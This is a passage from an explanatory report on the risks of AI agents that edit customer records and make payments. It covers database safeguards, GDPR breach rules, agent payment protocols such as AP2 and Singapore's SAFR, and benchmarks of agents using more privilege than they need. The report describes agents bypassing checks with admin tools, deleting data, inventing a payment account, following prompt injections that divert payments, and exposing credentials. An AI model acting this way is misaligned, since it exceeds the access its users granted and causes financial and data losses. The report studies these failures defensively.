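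GPT-4o's results were closer to the second pattern. It averaged 61%, which would give a pass^8 of about 2% if all tasks were equally difficult. Its actual pass^8 was around 25%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also considers τ-bench suitable for measuring consistency, partly because errors can build up over a long conversation. However, the new scores from Yano and colleagues are averages over three attempts, so they don't measure how consistent current models are.

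#### Harder policies

The shop's policy is short enough to give the agent in full, but a bank's policies may fill hundreds of documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a banking version of τ-bench with 698 documents and 97 tasks, which need about nine or ten tool calls on average. The agent starts with 14 tools and can find another 51 only by reading about them, so its action space grows as it works. The best success rates were 25.5% for a single attempt and 13.4% for four successes in a row. Claude Opus 4.5 completed only 39.7% of the tasks even when the researchers gave it exactly the documents it needed.

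Some of these failures could easily happen at a retailer. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a payment and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, but many agents carried out the requests in the order she made them. In another, a customer claimed that the bank had approved all her disputes, and many agents credited her account without checking, even though the system had just shown that one was still under review. A check in the tool would have prevented those credits.

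Scores on the banking test have roughly doubled since, but the best model still fails about half the tasks. Qwen3.8 Max scores 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranking from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar weakness in a broader test of office work. Scores were 58% for email but only 26% for human resources and 28% for IT support, which involve detailed policies.

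In September the company replaced the banking test in its main index with one that scores a task zero if the agent violates any guardrail, according to Artificial Analysis. The new test suits customer records better, because an agent that completes a task by breaking a rule can do more harm than one that gives up.

CRMArena-Pro provides limited evidence about changing records, because its agents had only two tools, both for searching. To assign a support case, for example, an agent had to name the right queue but never moved the case. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when the request contained all the details and 35% when they had to ask for some of them. In nine of the 20 failed conversations that Huang and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't collected all the information it needed. An agent that can alter records may fill such a gap with a guess and save it.

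### Safeguards for data

The retailer can limit an agent's mistakes in the database itself, whatever the model does. It can start with the columns that the agent's login may change. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, the command is:

```sql
GRANT UPDATE (email, phone, delivery_address)
  ON customers TO records_agent;
```

The tool's definition already lists the same three fields, but the database will enforce the limit even if the tool has a bug. Limiting each command to one customer's record would stop a bulk command but not 300 separate calls, so the software should also cap how many customers' records the agent can change in an hour.

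A transaction groups several steps so that the database applies all of them or none. It also lets the software check the result before making it permanent:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE customers
   SET delivery_address = '14 Mill Lane, Leeds',
       version = 8
 WHERE customer_id = 'C-20417'
   AND version = 7;
-- The software checks that exactly one row changed.
-- If not, it sends ROLLBACK instead of COMMIT.
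COMMIT;
```

The version number keeps the agent from overwriting other people's edits. If an employee has edited the record since the agent read it, the version is no longer 7, so the command changes nothing and the agent has to read the record again. But a transaction doesn't check whether Mill Lane is the right address, and the software can't roll it back after `COMMIT`.

Drafts let a person judge the value. The agent saves a proposed change in a separate table, and the customer database stays the same until someone approves it. Railway offers something similar for hosting changes. Users can compare them side by side with the current settings and discard them one at a time. Since people tire of approving everything, the retailer could reserve drafts for changes that are harder to undo or easier to abuse, such as a new email address followed by an expensive order.

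Version history keeps the old value, the new value and the run of the agent that made each change. With it, the retailer can repair Monday night's 300 addresses without restoring a backup:

```sql
UPDATE customers AS c
   SET delivery_address = h.old_value
  FROM customer_history AS h
 WHERE h.customer_id = c.customer_id
   AND h.run_id = 'monday-night'
   AND h.field = 'delivery_address'
   AND c.delivery_address = h.new_value;
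```

The last line skips anyone whose address has changed again since Monday, so the 90 customers who corrected their own details keep their corrections. The agent's login must not be able to edit the history table, or a faulty run could damage the records needed to undo its changes.

With soft deletion, the database marks a record as deleted and hides it, but removes it only after a delay. When PocketOS lost its data, Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used an older route that deleted data immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the delay to that route. A safeguard that covers only the screens people use doesn't protect against an agent that sends requests directly. The delay also has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes records at six on a Friday evening, the 48 hours run out before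 anyone returns to the office.

Backups remain necessary for errors that the other safeguards miss, such as a schema change that also damages the history table. The retailer should keep them under a different account, so that no credential the agent can reach can delete them, and should practise restoring them. Abdelwahab recommends tokens that cover only the task at hand, but goes too far in claiming that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's own MCP server because its tools are predefined. Predefined tools can still combine in harmful ways, and the PocketOS agent never used the route that Railway had designed for agents.

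Safeguards that preserve old data can conflict with a customer's right to have her data erased. If she asks the retailer to delete her record, it can't keep her details indefinitely in a hidden row or a history table. It needs a fixed date for removing them and a way to repeat the erasure if it restores an older backup.

### When an error is a personal data breach

Article 4(12) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The UK's version, which would apply to a retailer in Leeds, uses the same definition. An agent that accidentally deletes the customer table has therefore probably caused a breach, even if nobody outside the company saw the data. Regulators also count a temporary loss of access,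 so the deletion can still be a breach even if the company recovers the data a day later.

A single wrong address is less clearly a breach of security. If an attacker's message caused the change, security has failed. If the agent misread an honest request, the retailer could argue that it broke the rule on accurate data but did not breach security. That argument weakens if the kettle's invoice, which shows the customer's name and purchases, arrives at someone else's house, because the retailer has then disclosed her data to the wrong person. The GDPR also requires the retailer to send any correction to everyone who received the wrong data, such as the catalogue printer, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

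Article 33 requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. One catalogue sent to a customer's sister would probably fall under this exception, but 300 changed email addresses that let an attacker into people's accounts would not. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must usually tell them as well. It must also record every breach, including those it doesn't report.

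The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, not when the agent makes the mistake. If the retailer establishes at 3 p.m. on Tuesday that the agent altered hundreds of accounts the week before, it has until 3 p.m. on Friday. When another company hosts the data or runs the agent on the retailer's behalf, that company must tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay.

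A breach notice should say, where possible, roughly how many people and records the breach affects. A retailer with a version history can count the rows the agent changed in the faulty run in minutes. Without one, it may have to compare the live database with an old backup and work out which differences came from the agent. The law lets it send the details in stages.

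## What changes when an agent can make payments?

When the records agent saves a wrong address, the retailer can restore the old one from its own history table. The retailer can't reverse a payment on its own, because a payment also changes the accounts of at least one other organisation. Reversing it depends on that organisation's rules and often on the recipient's willingness to return the money. The retailer's potential loss therefore depends on how its payments agent pays, whom it pays, and how often the model makes mistakes.

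### One card payment, from approval to dispute

Suppose the retailer's box supplier accepts cards, and `pay_supplier` can charge the company card. The agent orders £300 of cardboard boxes.

| Stage | What happens | Who can still stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The bank that issued the card checks the request and reserves £300 | The retailer's software, by not sending the request, or the bank, by declining it |
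| Capture | The supplier claims the reserved money, often when it ships the boxes | The supplier, by cancelling the sale instead |
| Settlement | The money moves between the two banks, usually within a few working days | Usually nobody, so the money has to come back as a new payment |
| Refund | The supplier sends £300 back to the card | The supplier decides |
| Dispute | The retailer asks its bank to reverse the payment, often within about four months | The bank and the card network, after the supplier has had a chance to answer |

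The retailer has full control only before authorisation. If a clerk notices the order an hour later, the supplier will probably cancel it, because the boxes haven't left the warehouse. If the clerk notices a week later, they have to ask for a refund. A dispute works best when the seller has done something wrong, such as failing to deliver. If the agent ordered ten times too many boxes and the supplier delivered all of them, the retailer has a weak case.

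An instant bank transfer skips most of these stages. The money usually arrives within seconds, and the sender's bank can't simply take it back. It can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but that generally requires the recipient's consent, and a thief will have moved the money by then. A scheduled transfer is much safer because the retailer can cancel it until the money leaves. Few suppliers need their money within seconds, so the retailer could have the agent schedule every payment for the next afternoon and lose almost nothing.

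No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. Once the network confirms it, only the recipient can send the money back. Stablecoins, which are tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency, are a partial exception. The companies that issue them can often freeze tokens at a particular address, but this helps only if someone reports the theft before the thief exchanges them.

### Refunds, known suppliers and new recipients

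The payments agent carries the least risk from attackers when it refunds customers. `issue_refund` sends money only to the card that paid for the order, and the software can reject any refund larger than the original payment. An attacker who kept an £80 lamp and tricked the agent into refunding him would gain only the lamp, and the retailer would have his delivery address. A mistake by the agent could cost far more. If it misread a product recall and refunded 1,400 orders averaging £50, the retailer would be £70,000 short and couldn't charge the customers' cards again without their consent.

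When the agent pays a known supplier, the likely errors are paying an invoice twice or paying the wrong amount. The supplier wants to keep the retailer's business, so it will normally repay the money or deduct it from the next bill. The danger is a fraudulent invoice that lists a new bank account for the supplier. If the agent can use that account, it will pay someone else under the supplier's name. `pay_supplier` should therefore accept only a supplier's reference number and look up the bank account in a list that the agent can't edit.

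Paying a new recipient is the worst case because an attacker can choose the account. Many banks now compare the recipient's name with the name on the account before a transfer, which catches some fraud. But a fraudster can open an account in a plausible name, and an agent that has accepted a false invoice may ignore the bank's warning. One successful injection could cost the retailer the largest transfer its limits allow, with little chance of recovering the money.

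All these payments could be for £500 and use the same bank login. A rule based only on the amount would treat them alike, so the retailer would do better to let the agent pay existing suppliers and have an employee add new ones.

### Narrowing an agent's authority to pay

Some people give their agent the login to their bank account, which usually lets it do everything they can do with the account. Several other methods let it make only certain payments. Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, advised against sharing the login in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. He said there was too little assurance that it was safe.

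A **spending cap** can limit each payment without limiting the total. If the agent can send ten payments a minute of up to £500 each and staff need 30 minutes to stop it, the retailer could lose up to 10 × 30 × £500 = £150,000. The retailer therefore needs a daily cap as well. Without one, even a well-meaning agent might get round the £500 limit by paying a £2,000 invoice in four parts.

A recipient list limits who the agent can pay. It doesn't prevent duplicate payments to people on the list, and it fails if the agent can add recipients.

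A **single-use token** replaces a card number and works for one purchase, usually at one shop and up to a set amount. A thief who copies it after that purchase can't use it. However, the token doesn't show whether the customer wanted what the agent bought.

A **signed instruction** can cover that as well. The customer approves a statement of what the agent may buy, and software adds a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the statement since.

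If the bank or payment processor enforces any of these limits, that limit holds even when the retailer's own software has a bug.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that today's payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, so a shop can't verify that an agent's customer authorised a purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on signed instructions called mandates. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

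A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and a *payment mandate* covers how it may pay. Each can be open, which means that it sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which means that it authorises one particular purchase. In the documentation's worked example, a customer lets an agent buy a pair of gold trainers for up to $200 while she is away:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One specifies the shoes, the quantity and the shop. The other specifies the shop and the $200 maximum, and refers to the first.
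2. A *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model, shows her the conditions. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. They expire after an hour, and only an agent with a particular key can use them.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout for one pair at $199.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that checkout and a payment of exactly $199. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the item or price.
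5. The *credential provider*, which supplies the means of payment, checks the payment against her conditions and issues a token.
6. The shop checks the cart against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. Both then issue signed receipts.

If the customer is present, she approves the closed mandates herself and doesn't need open ones. A shop can require an absent customer to return, for instance when her conditions don't identify a specific product.

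The conditions can be fairly flexible. A customer might allow either red or blue shoes plus one pair of socks. The shop's software would then reject a cart with both pairs of shoes, or one without the socks. For repeat purchases, a mandate can limit how often the agent pays and how much it spends in total. The retailer could allow a monthly order of boxes with conditions like these, leaving out the signatures and keys:

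```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "box-01", "name": "Aire Boxes" }] },
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "GBP", "max": 30000 },
    { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
      "frequency": "MONTHLY", "max_occurrences": 12 },
    { "type": "payment.budget",
      "currency": "GBP", "max": 3000.00 }
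  ]
}
```

The agent could spend up to £300 a month, and ten orders at that limit would use up the £3,000 budget. The amount range is in pence, while the budget appears to be in pounds. AP2's documentation defines the range as a whole number of minor units (pence or cents), but its short example gives a maximum of 100.50. A programmer who followed the example could read the limit of 30000 as £30,000 instead of £300.

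#### A valid payment for the wrong thing

A purchase can pass all of AP2's checks and still be a mistake. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, does not cover how the agent works out what the customer wants. If she asks for running shoes and the agent drafts a mandate for fashion trainers, she has to notice the error on the approval screen, because once she approves, every signature is valid. The agent may also pay $199 for shoes that another shop on her list sells for $120, because both prices are below her $200 limit.

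The shop might learn how much she is willing to pay. AP2 lets a shop act as its own payment processor, and in the sample flow the processor checks the open payment mandate, which contains the $200 maximum. A shop that adjusts its prices for each customer could then ask for $199.

AP2 also relies partly on the agent to follow the rules. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires the other parties to do their checks in ordinary code. But to stop the agent from using one approval for several purchases, it prohibits the agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one. A faulty or hijacked agent might ignore that rule. Two shops that each see only their own checkout couldn't detect this, but the credential provider could if it recorded which mandates the agent has used, as it must do anyway to enforce a budget.

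If the customer disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts are good evidence of what she approved and what the shop agreed to sell. This evidence would help her if the agent bought from the wrong shop or exceeded the limit, but it would work against her if she had approved the wrong shoes. The specification doesn't include rules for who should win a dispute.

The retailer's payments agent would have limited use for AP2, which is designed for buying from a shop that produces a signed checkout. Refunds and ordinary invoices don't fit that pattern. The retailer is more likely to use AP2 as a seller, when its customers send agents to shop for them.

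### What rival schemes do differently

OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. The customer confirms the order in the chat, and the shop receives a token that works only for that shop, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. The shop then takes payment much as it would for any other sale. ACP is simpler than AP2 because the shop doesn't have to check a customer's signed shopping conditions, but it offers less proof of what the customer wanted if she wasn't there to confirm the cart.

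The card networks focus more on identifying the agent. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their web requests so a shop can tell an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them their own payment tokens, so the bank can see that an agent made the purchase.

These schemes can work together. Eco, a vendor in this market, classes AP2 and TAP as ways to authorise a purchase and ACP as a way to check out. Each also leaves some failures to the others or to the customer:

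| Scheme | What it mainly establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The purchase meets conditions that the customer approved | The conditions don't match what she wanted |
| ACP | The token is valid for this shop and amount | She confirms a cart without noticing the wrong item |
| Visa's and Mastercard's schemes | A recognised agent is making the purchase | The recognised agent chooses badly or follows an injected instruction |

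AP2's first version focused on "pull" payments, such as cards, in which the seller collects the money. The current documentation still lists instant bank transfers as future work, though it includes a sample that uses x402, a stablecoin payment protocol. AP2's card support is therefore the most mature, and cards were already the easiest payments to reverse.

### How many payment tools are there?

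Developers, by contrast, have published many more payment tools. In the survey of public MCP servers described earlier, Stein found 46 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 in January 2026. There was a notable concentration in cryptocurrency, probably in part because a developer can create a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank's permission. Cryptocurrency payments are the easiest to connect to an agent, but they are also among the hardest to reverse.

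The number of published payment servers grew about 26-fold, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 35-fold over roughly the same period. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payment tools grew along with other tools rather than faster. A published server may have no users, and the count doesn't measure how much money agents have moved.

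Stein also sorts the payment tools by level of autonomy. These levels can only describe what a tool makes possible, because a developer could connect a fully automatic wallet to an agent that asks for approval before every transfer.

According to Stein, criminals have already manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. These losses are small for payment fraud, but few agents control much money yet.

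The UK's financial authorities took part in a trial of Stein's monitoring method. Stein mentions the possibility of "agent bank runs", in which many agents withdraw money at once and leave a bank short of cash, though the study calls such large-scale risks mostly theoretical. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports a related concern from Chia that agents could move customers' money faster and for smaller gains, which would affect how banks manage their liquidity. For example, an agent could move savings to an account that pays 0.1 percentage points more, a difference that a person may ignore.

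### Experiments with agents that handle money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested whether an agent could run a business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

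The shop lost money. The agent gave discounts to staff, who were nearly all of its customers, and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It didn't accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A spending cap would have limited the losses on the cubes but wouldn't have made them profitable. A list of approved recipients wouldn't have caught the invented account, because customers were making those payments.

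In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools for tracking stock and customers. The shop then mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Because the model and the tools changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The experiment also took place in one friendly office whose staff enjoyed teasing the agent, so its losses are a poor guide to what an ordinary shop would lose.

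Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested buying on a larger scale, but with simulated money, in a market of 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent had to find a business that offered what its user wanted, such as a particular meal, then agree on terms and pay. The customer agent's score was the value of the purchase to the user minus the price.

The agents tended to accept the first reasonable offer, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. Most also did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. Models varied widely in how well they resisted businesses that used fake credentials or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks, while some injections diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the attackers.

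These models are more than a year old, and current ones may be much harder to manipulate. The preference for early offers is still worth testing for, because payment controls won't detect it. The customer paid more than she needed to or got a worse meal, but she authorised the purchase, the business delivered, and the price was within the limit.

### Who bears the loss?

In both the US and the EU, a consumer's protection depends largely on whether she authorised the payment. US law generally limits her liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. For debit cards and electronic bank transfers, Regulation E sets the same limit if she promptly reports a lost or stolen card or login, and higher limits if she delays. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires banks to refund unauthorised payments quickly. In many cases, banks can charge her at most €50, unless she acted fraudulently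 or with gross negligence.

These rules work well enough when a thief steals the agent's card token and uses it elsewhere, because nobody authorised that payment. They are harder to apply when the customer's own agent made the payment.

Suppose a customer tells her agent to spend up to $100, and it uses her bank login to spend $900. Under Regulation E, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The bank could argue that she gave the agent her login and is therefore liable for the payment. She could reply that software isn't a "person", or that an attacker made the payment by injecting instructions. The rule is written for a customer who lends her card to another person, so its wording doesn't settle whether the agent's payment was unauthorised.

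Under PSD2, the test is whether the payer consented in the way she had agreed with her bank. The bank has to prove that she did, and a record that someone used her login isn't necessarily enough. But if she approved a broad instruction such as "buy what I need for the party", the bank can argue that she consented to everything the agent bought. A signed AP2 mandate would make the $900 case much clearer because it would show that the limit was $100, but it would do little to settle a dispute about what she needed for the party.

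When the agent buys the wrong thing within its limits, the payment is probably authorised, so the user has to go to the seller instead of the bank. EU consumers can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, and for shoes that right may be more useful than any payment rule.

The retailer has less protection because it is a business. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, and PSD2 lets banks and business customers agree to set aside several of its liability rules. The UK's compulsory refunds for bank transfer fraud cover consumers, very small businesses and charities who are tricked into paying, but not a larger retailer. If the retailer's payments agent sends £5,000 to a fraudster, the retailer will probably bear the loss unless the agent's supplier has agreed by contract to cover it.

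Regulators haven't settled the question either. At the Singapore FinTech Festival in November, Chia asked who is responsible if agents "transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction", according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. Under the "Know Your Agent" protocol that MAS plans to develop, a bank would learn who an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do, and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide which of the agent's payments to accept.

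### Singapore's checkpoint before each payment

On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It proposes a checkpoint between an agent's decision to act and the action itself. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components. Suppose a bank runs a payments agent for its business customers, and the agent proposes to pay £450 to the box supplier:

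1. **Agent identity** checks the agent against a register before anything else happens.
2. **The controls repository** supplies the rules that apply, which may come from the law, the bank's policies or the customer's own instructions. The retailer might allow payments of up to £500 to existing suppliers.
3. **The disposition engine** compares the payment with the rules and chooses one of four outcomes. It could execute the £450 payment automatically, escalate a £900 one to a person, or deny a payment to an account linked to fraud. The fourth outcome, "observe", lets a payment through but flags it for monitoring.
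4. **The audit log** records the decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Throughout the process, a structured record contains the agent's proposed action, its reasons, and its evidence. The reasons call for some caution, because a model that has misread an invoice will give a sincere-looking reason for paying it. The disposition engine should therefore rely on facts it can check elsewhere, such as the supplier's account number.

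A bank can build SAFR into its systems in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. The agent can produce the record itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the requests an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway seems safer for agents the bank didn't build, because it doesn't rely on them to produce the record. But it works only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent that also had a browser and the customer's banking login could bypass it.

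Like AP2, SAFR is better at catching payments that break a rule than payments that are unwise. If the retailer already has a year's supply of boxes, the £450 payment will go through unless someone has written a rule about stock levels. But SAFR can cover more kinds of action than AP2, including refunds and ordinary supplier payments, because it checks any action the bank routes through it. Visa, Mastercard, the stablecoin company Circle and several banks and insurers contributed examples of its use. Tan reports that MAS has released open-source code that companies can experiment with.

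SAFR isn't regulation. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't anticipate future guidance or expectations. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) still advises companies to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because several earlier MAS frameworks for AI began as voluntary work with industry and later shaped how MAS supervises companies. That pattern makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't confirm it.

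MAS's separate guidelines on AI risk, published on 7 October, do set expectations. They apply in two phases, from October 2027 and October 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The guidelines keep a bank accountable for AI in the services it delivers, even if another company built or runs the AI. A bank that offers the retailer a payments agent therefore couldn't simply blame the agent's developer for a wrong payment. If the retailer brings its own agent, the bank isn't providing the AI, and Chia's question about who is responsible remains open.

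## Do agents use more access than they need, and what restrains them?

A retailer that expects to bear the loss from a wrong payment has good reason to give its payments agent as little access as possible. Security engineers call this rule least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule limits the damage from a mistake or a break-in, because a program can't misuse access it doesn't have.

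An agent decides how to use its access as it works. If it has both a narrow tool and a broad tool for the same job, the retailer depends on the model to choose the narrow one.

### Choosing a broad tool when a narrow one would do

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models choose a higher-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one would do. Its test, ToolPrivBench, has 544 invented scenarios in eight fields, including business, databases and healthcare. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone.

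The tools are simulated. Each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the first call and works on the second. The higher-privilege tools work immediately. The agent has five turns, and it fails if it uses a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one.

In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, called the ordinary enrolment tool and received an error with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, it called `admin_force_entry_tool`, which enrolled the student by bypassing the university's usual constraints.

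Six of the 11 models used unnecessary privileges in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate at 64.9%, followed by Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Claude used unnecessary privileges in 14 scenarios, or 2.6%, calculated from its results for each kind of risk.

| Kind of excess | Scenarios | What the broader tool does | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.2 |
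|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority escalation | 139 | Uses administrator rights instead of a user's | 42.4% | 14.4% |
| Safety bypass | 116 | Skips a validation or approval step | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Data over-exposure | 99 | Retrieves more data than the task needs | 31.3% | 10.1% |
| Scope expansion | 99 | Affects more people or systems than intended | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| Temporal persistence | 91 | Makes a lasting change where a temporary one would do | 27.5% | 16.5% |

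The temporary errors caused much of the switching to higher-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool in 53 scenarios (9.7%), and about nine in ten of those choices followed an error. It chose one straight away in only five scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures reduce an agent's confidence in the narrow tools. Real payment systems time out, so a retailer that tests its agent only on working tools will probably undercount these cases.

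### Skills and private data

Many agents choose a skill, or written workflow, before they choose a tool. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on both choices, using requests about email, online shopping and files. For 600 requests, the model had to pick one of 20 skills. For another 1,543, it received the right skill, including a plain-language description of its limits, and had to pick tools from a list of 56 or 62. *FORTIS* ranked the skills and tools on five levels of privilege but didn't show the models the ranking. The broader options were usually more convenient because they needed fewer details.

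The models failed to pick a suitable skill for 35.5% to 52.7% of requests and a suitable tool for 45.2% to 66.6%. The wording of the request made a large difference. The models failed on 3.3% to 16.7% of skill choices when the request made the necessary authority nearly explicit, but on 75.3% to 87.3% when it hinted at a wider scope than the task needed.

Those rates overstate how often the models took dangerous privileges. A failure could also mean that the model gave no usable answer, which accounts for 22.8 percentage points of GPT-5.4's 66.6% failure rate on tools. The scoring also counted any tool outside the reference set as excess privilege, so an agent that looked at one harmless extra folder scored as badly as one that took administrator rights.

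*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents read more private data than the user asked for. For example, a banking agent asked for a customer's balance may also retrieve her transactions, savings and card details. The test has 720 requests in eight fields, each with six tools, and compares the tools an agent calls with the smallest set that would answer the request. Seven models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as they needed, or about 0.7 unnecessary ones per request. They called almost no extra tools for precise requests, but 2.7 times as many as necessary for vague ones.

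Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a standard formula for decisions under uncertainty. If *m* is the cost of missing a necessary tool and *c* is the cost of calling an unnecessary one, the agent should call a tool when:

```text
probability that the tool is needed  >  c / (m + c)
```

If missing a useful tool is four times as bad as calling an unnecessary one, the agent calls any tool whose chance of being useful is above 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. When a request is vague, more tools pass that threshold. Zhang and colleagues fitted this explanation to the results afterwards, and they don't claim that models actually perform the calculation.

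Some of the extra reading may have been helpful. Human judges reviewed 340 unnecessary calls and considered 71.2% of them unwanted, 17% neutral and 11.8% wanted. A customer who asks the retailer's records agent to check that "everything is right" with her account probably expects it to read more than her address.

### From simulated tools to real deployments

These rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used excess privileges in 2.6% of ToolPrivBench scenarios but in 56% of its tool choices in FORTIS. One likely reason is that ToolPrivBench tasks need only one tool, and some of the broad tools have names containing "admin" or "bypass". FORTIS tasks often need several tools, and the test penalises every extra one. Neither figure predicts how often the retailer's agents will use more access than they need. Comparisons between models on the same test are more reliable, because every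 model faced the same choices.

ToolPrivBench also guarantees errors and always offers three tools that are too powerful, whereas a well-designed deployment might offer none. On the other hand, its five turns are too few to show what an agent does after an hour of failures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out much of the complexity of real systems.

Tests of complete coding agents come closer to real use. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless tasks and recorded anything they did beyond the request, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had authorised, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. *SNARE* (2026) searched for scenarios likely to provoke overstepping and found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models.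 In one example, all four agents exposed live credentials while moving a database.

These studies used different methods, and all found that agents overreached even without an attacker, so the behaviour is hard to dismiss. How often it happens in ordinary companies is unknown, because every test used scenarios chosen to reveal it.

### Where a company can restrain an agent

A company can intervene at several points between the model and the action. For the payments agent, the options look like this:

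| Restraint | Where it acts | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The prompt | "Retry `pay_supplier` before you try anything else" | The model may not follow them |
| Training | The model | Rewards for completing tasks with narrow tools | It makes overreach rarer but doesn't rule it out |
| Hiding tools | The list of tools the model receives | `pay_supplier` appears only after a confirmation | Someone has to specify when each tool is necessary |
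| Outside checks | Between the request and the tool | The software rejects an unknown supplier | They catch only what the rule or checker recognises |
| Human approval | Between the request and the tool | A clerk approves payments above £500 | People start to approve out of habit |

#### Instructions and training

Yang and colleagues tried a prompt that told the agent to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions and retry before escalating. The prompt reduced unnecessary use of privilege in the three Qwen models they tested, but it helped less after the narrow tools had failed, when such instructions matter most.

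Models may already be able to recognise the risks they are warned about. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models recognised more than 98% of risky actions when asked about them directly, but behaved safely less than 26% of the time when acting as agents in the same situations. A safety prompt raised the share of safe behaviour from 9.1% to 53.6% for GPT-4o, but only from 4.9% to 16.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. These models are now old, and the starting figures are low partly because the researchers built the test from cases in which agents had already behaved riskily.

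Zhang and colleagues had more success when the prompt listed exactly the tools each request needed. Agents then called 0.96 times as many tools as necessary, and still called 95% of the required ones. But writing the list requires knowing in advance which tools each request needs. When the researchers added unneeded tools to the list, the agents' excess calls rose roughly in proportion.

They also had the agent review its own plan. Asking it to justify each call increased the unnecessary private data it read by 9%, apparently because the models treated a reason for a call as permission to make it. Telling it to remove unjustified calls worked better. The two steps together cut the unnecessary data it read by 43%, though the share of required tools that the agent called fell from 94% to 89%.

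Training had a larger effect on privilege. Yang and colleagues first showed three small Qwen models 1,994 examples of careful tool use, then trained them by reinforcement learning. The main rewards were:

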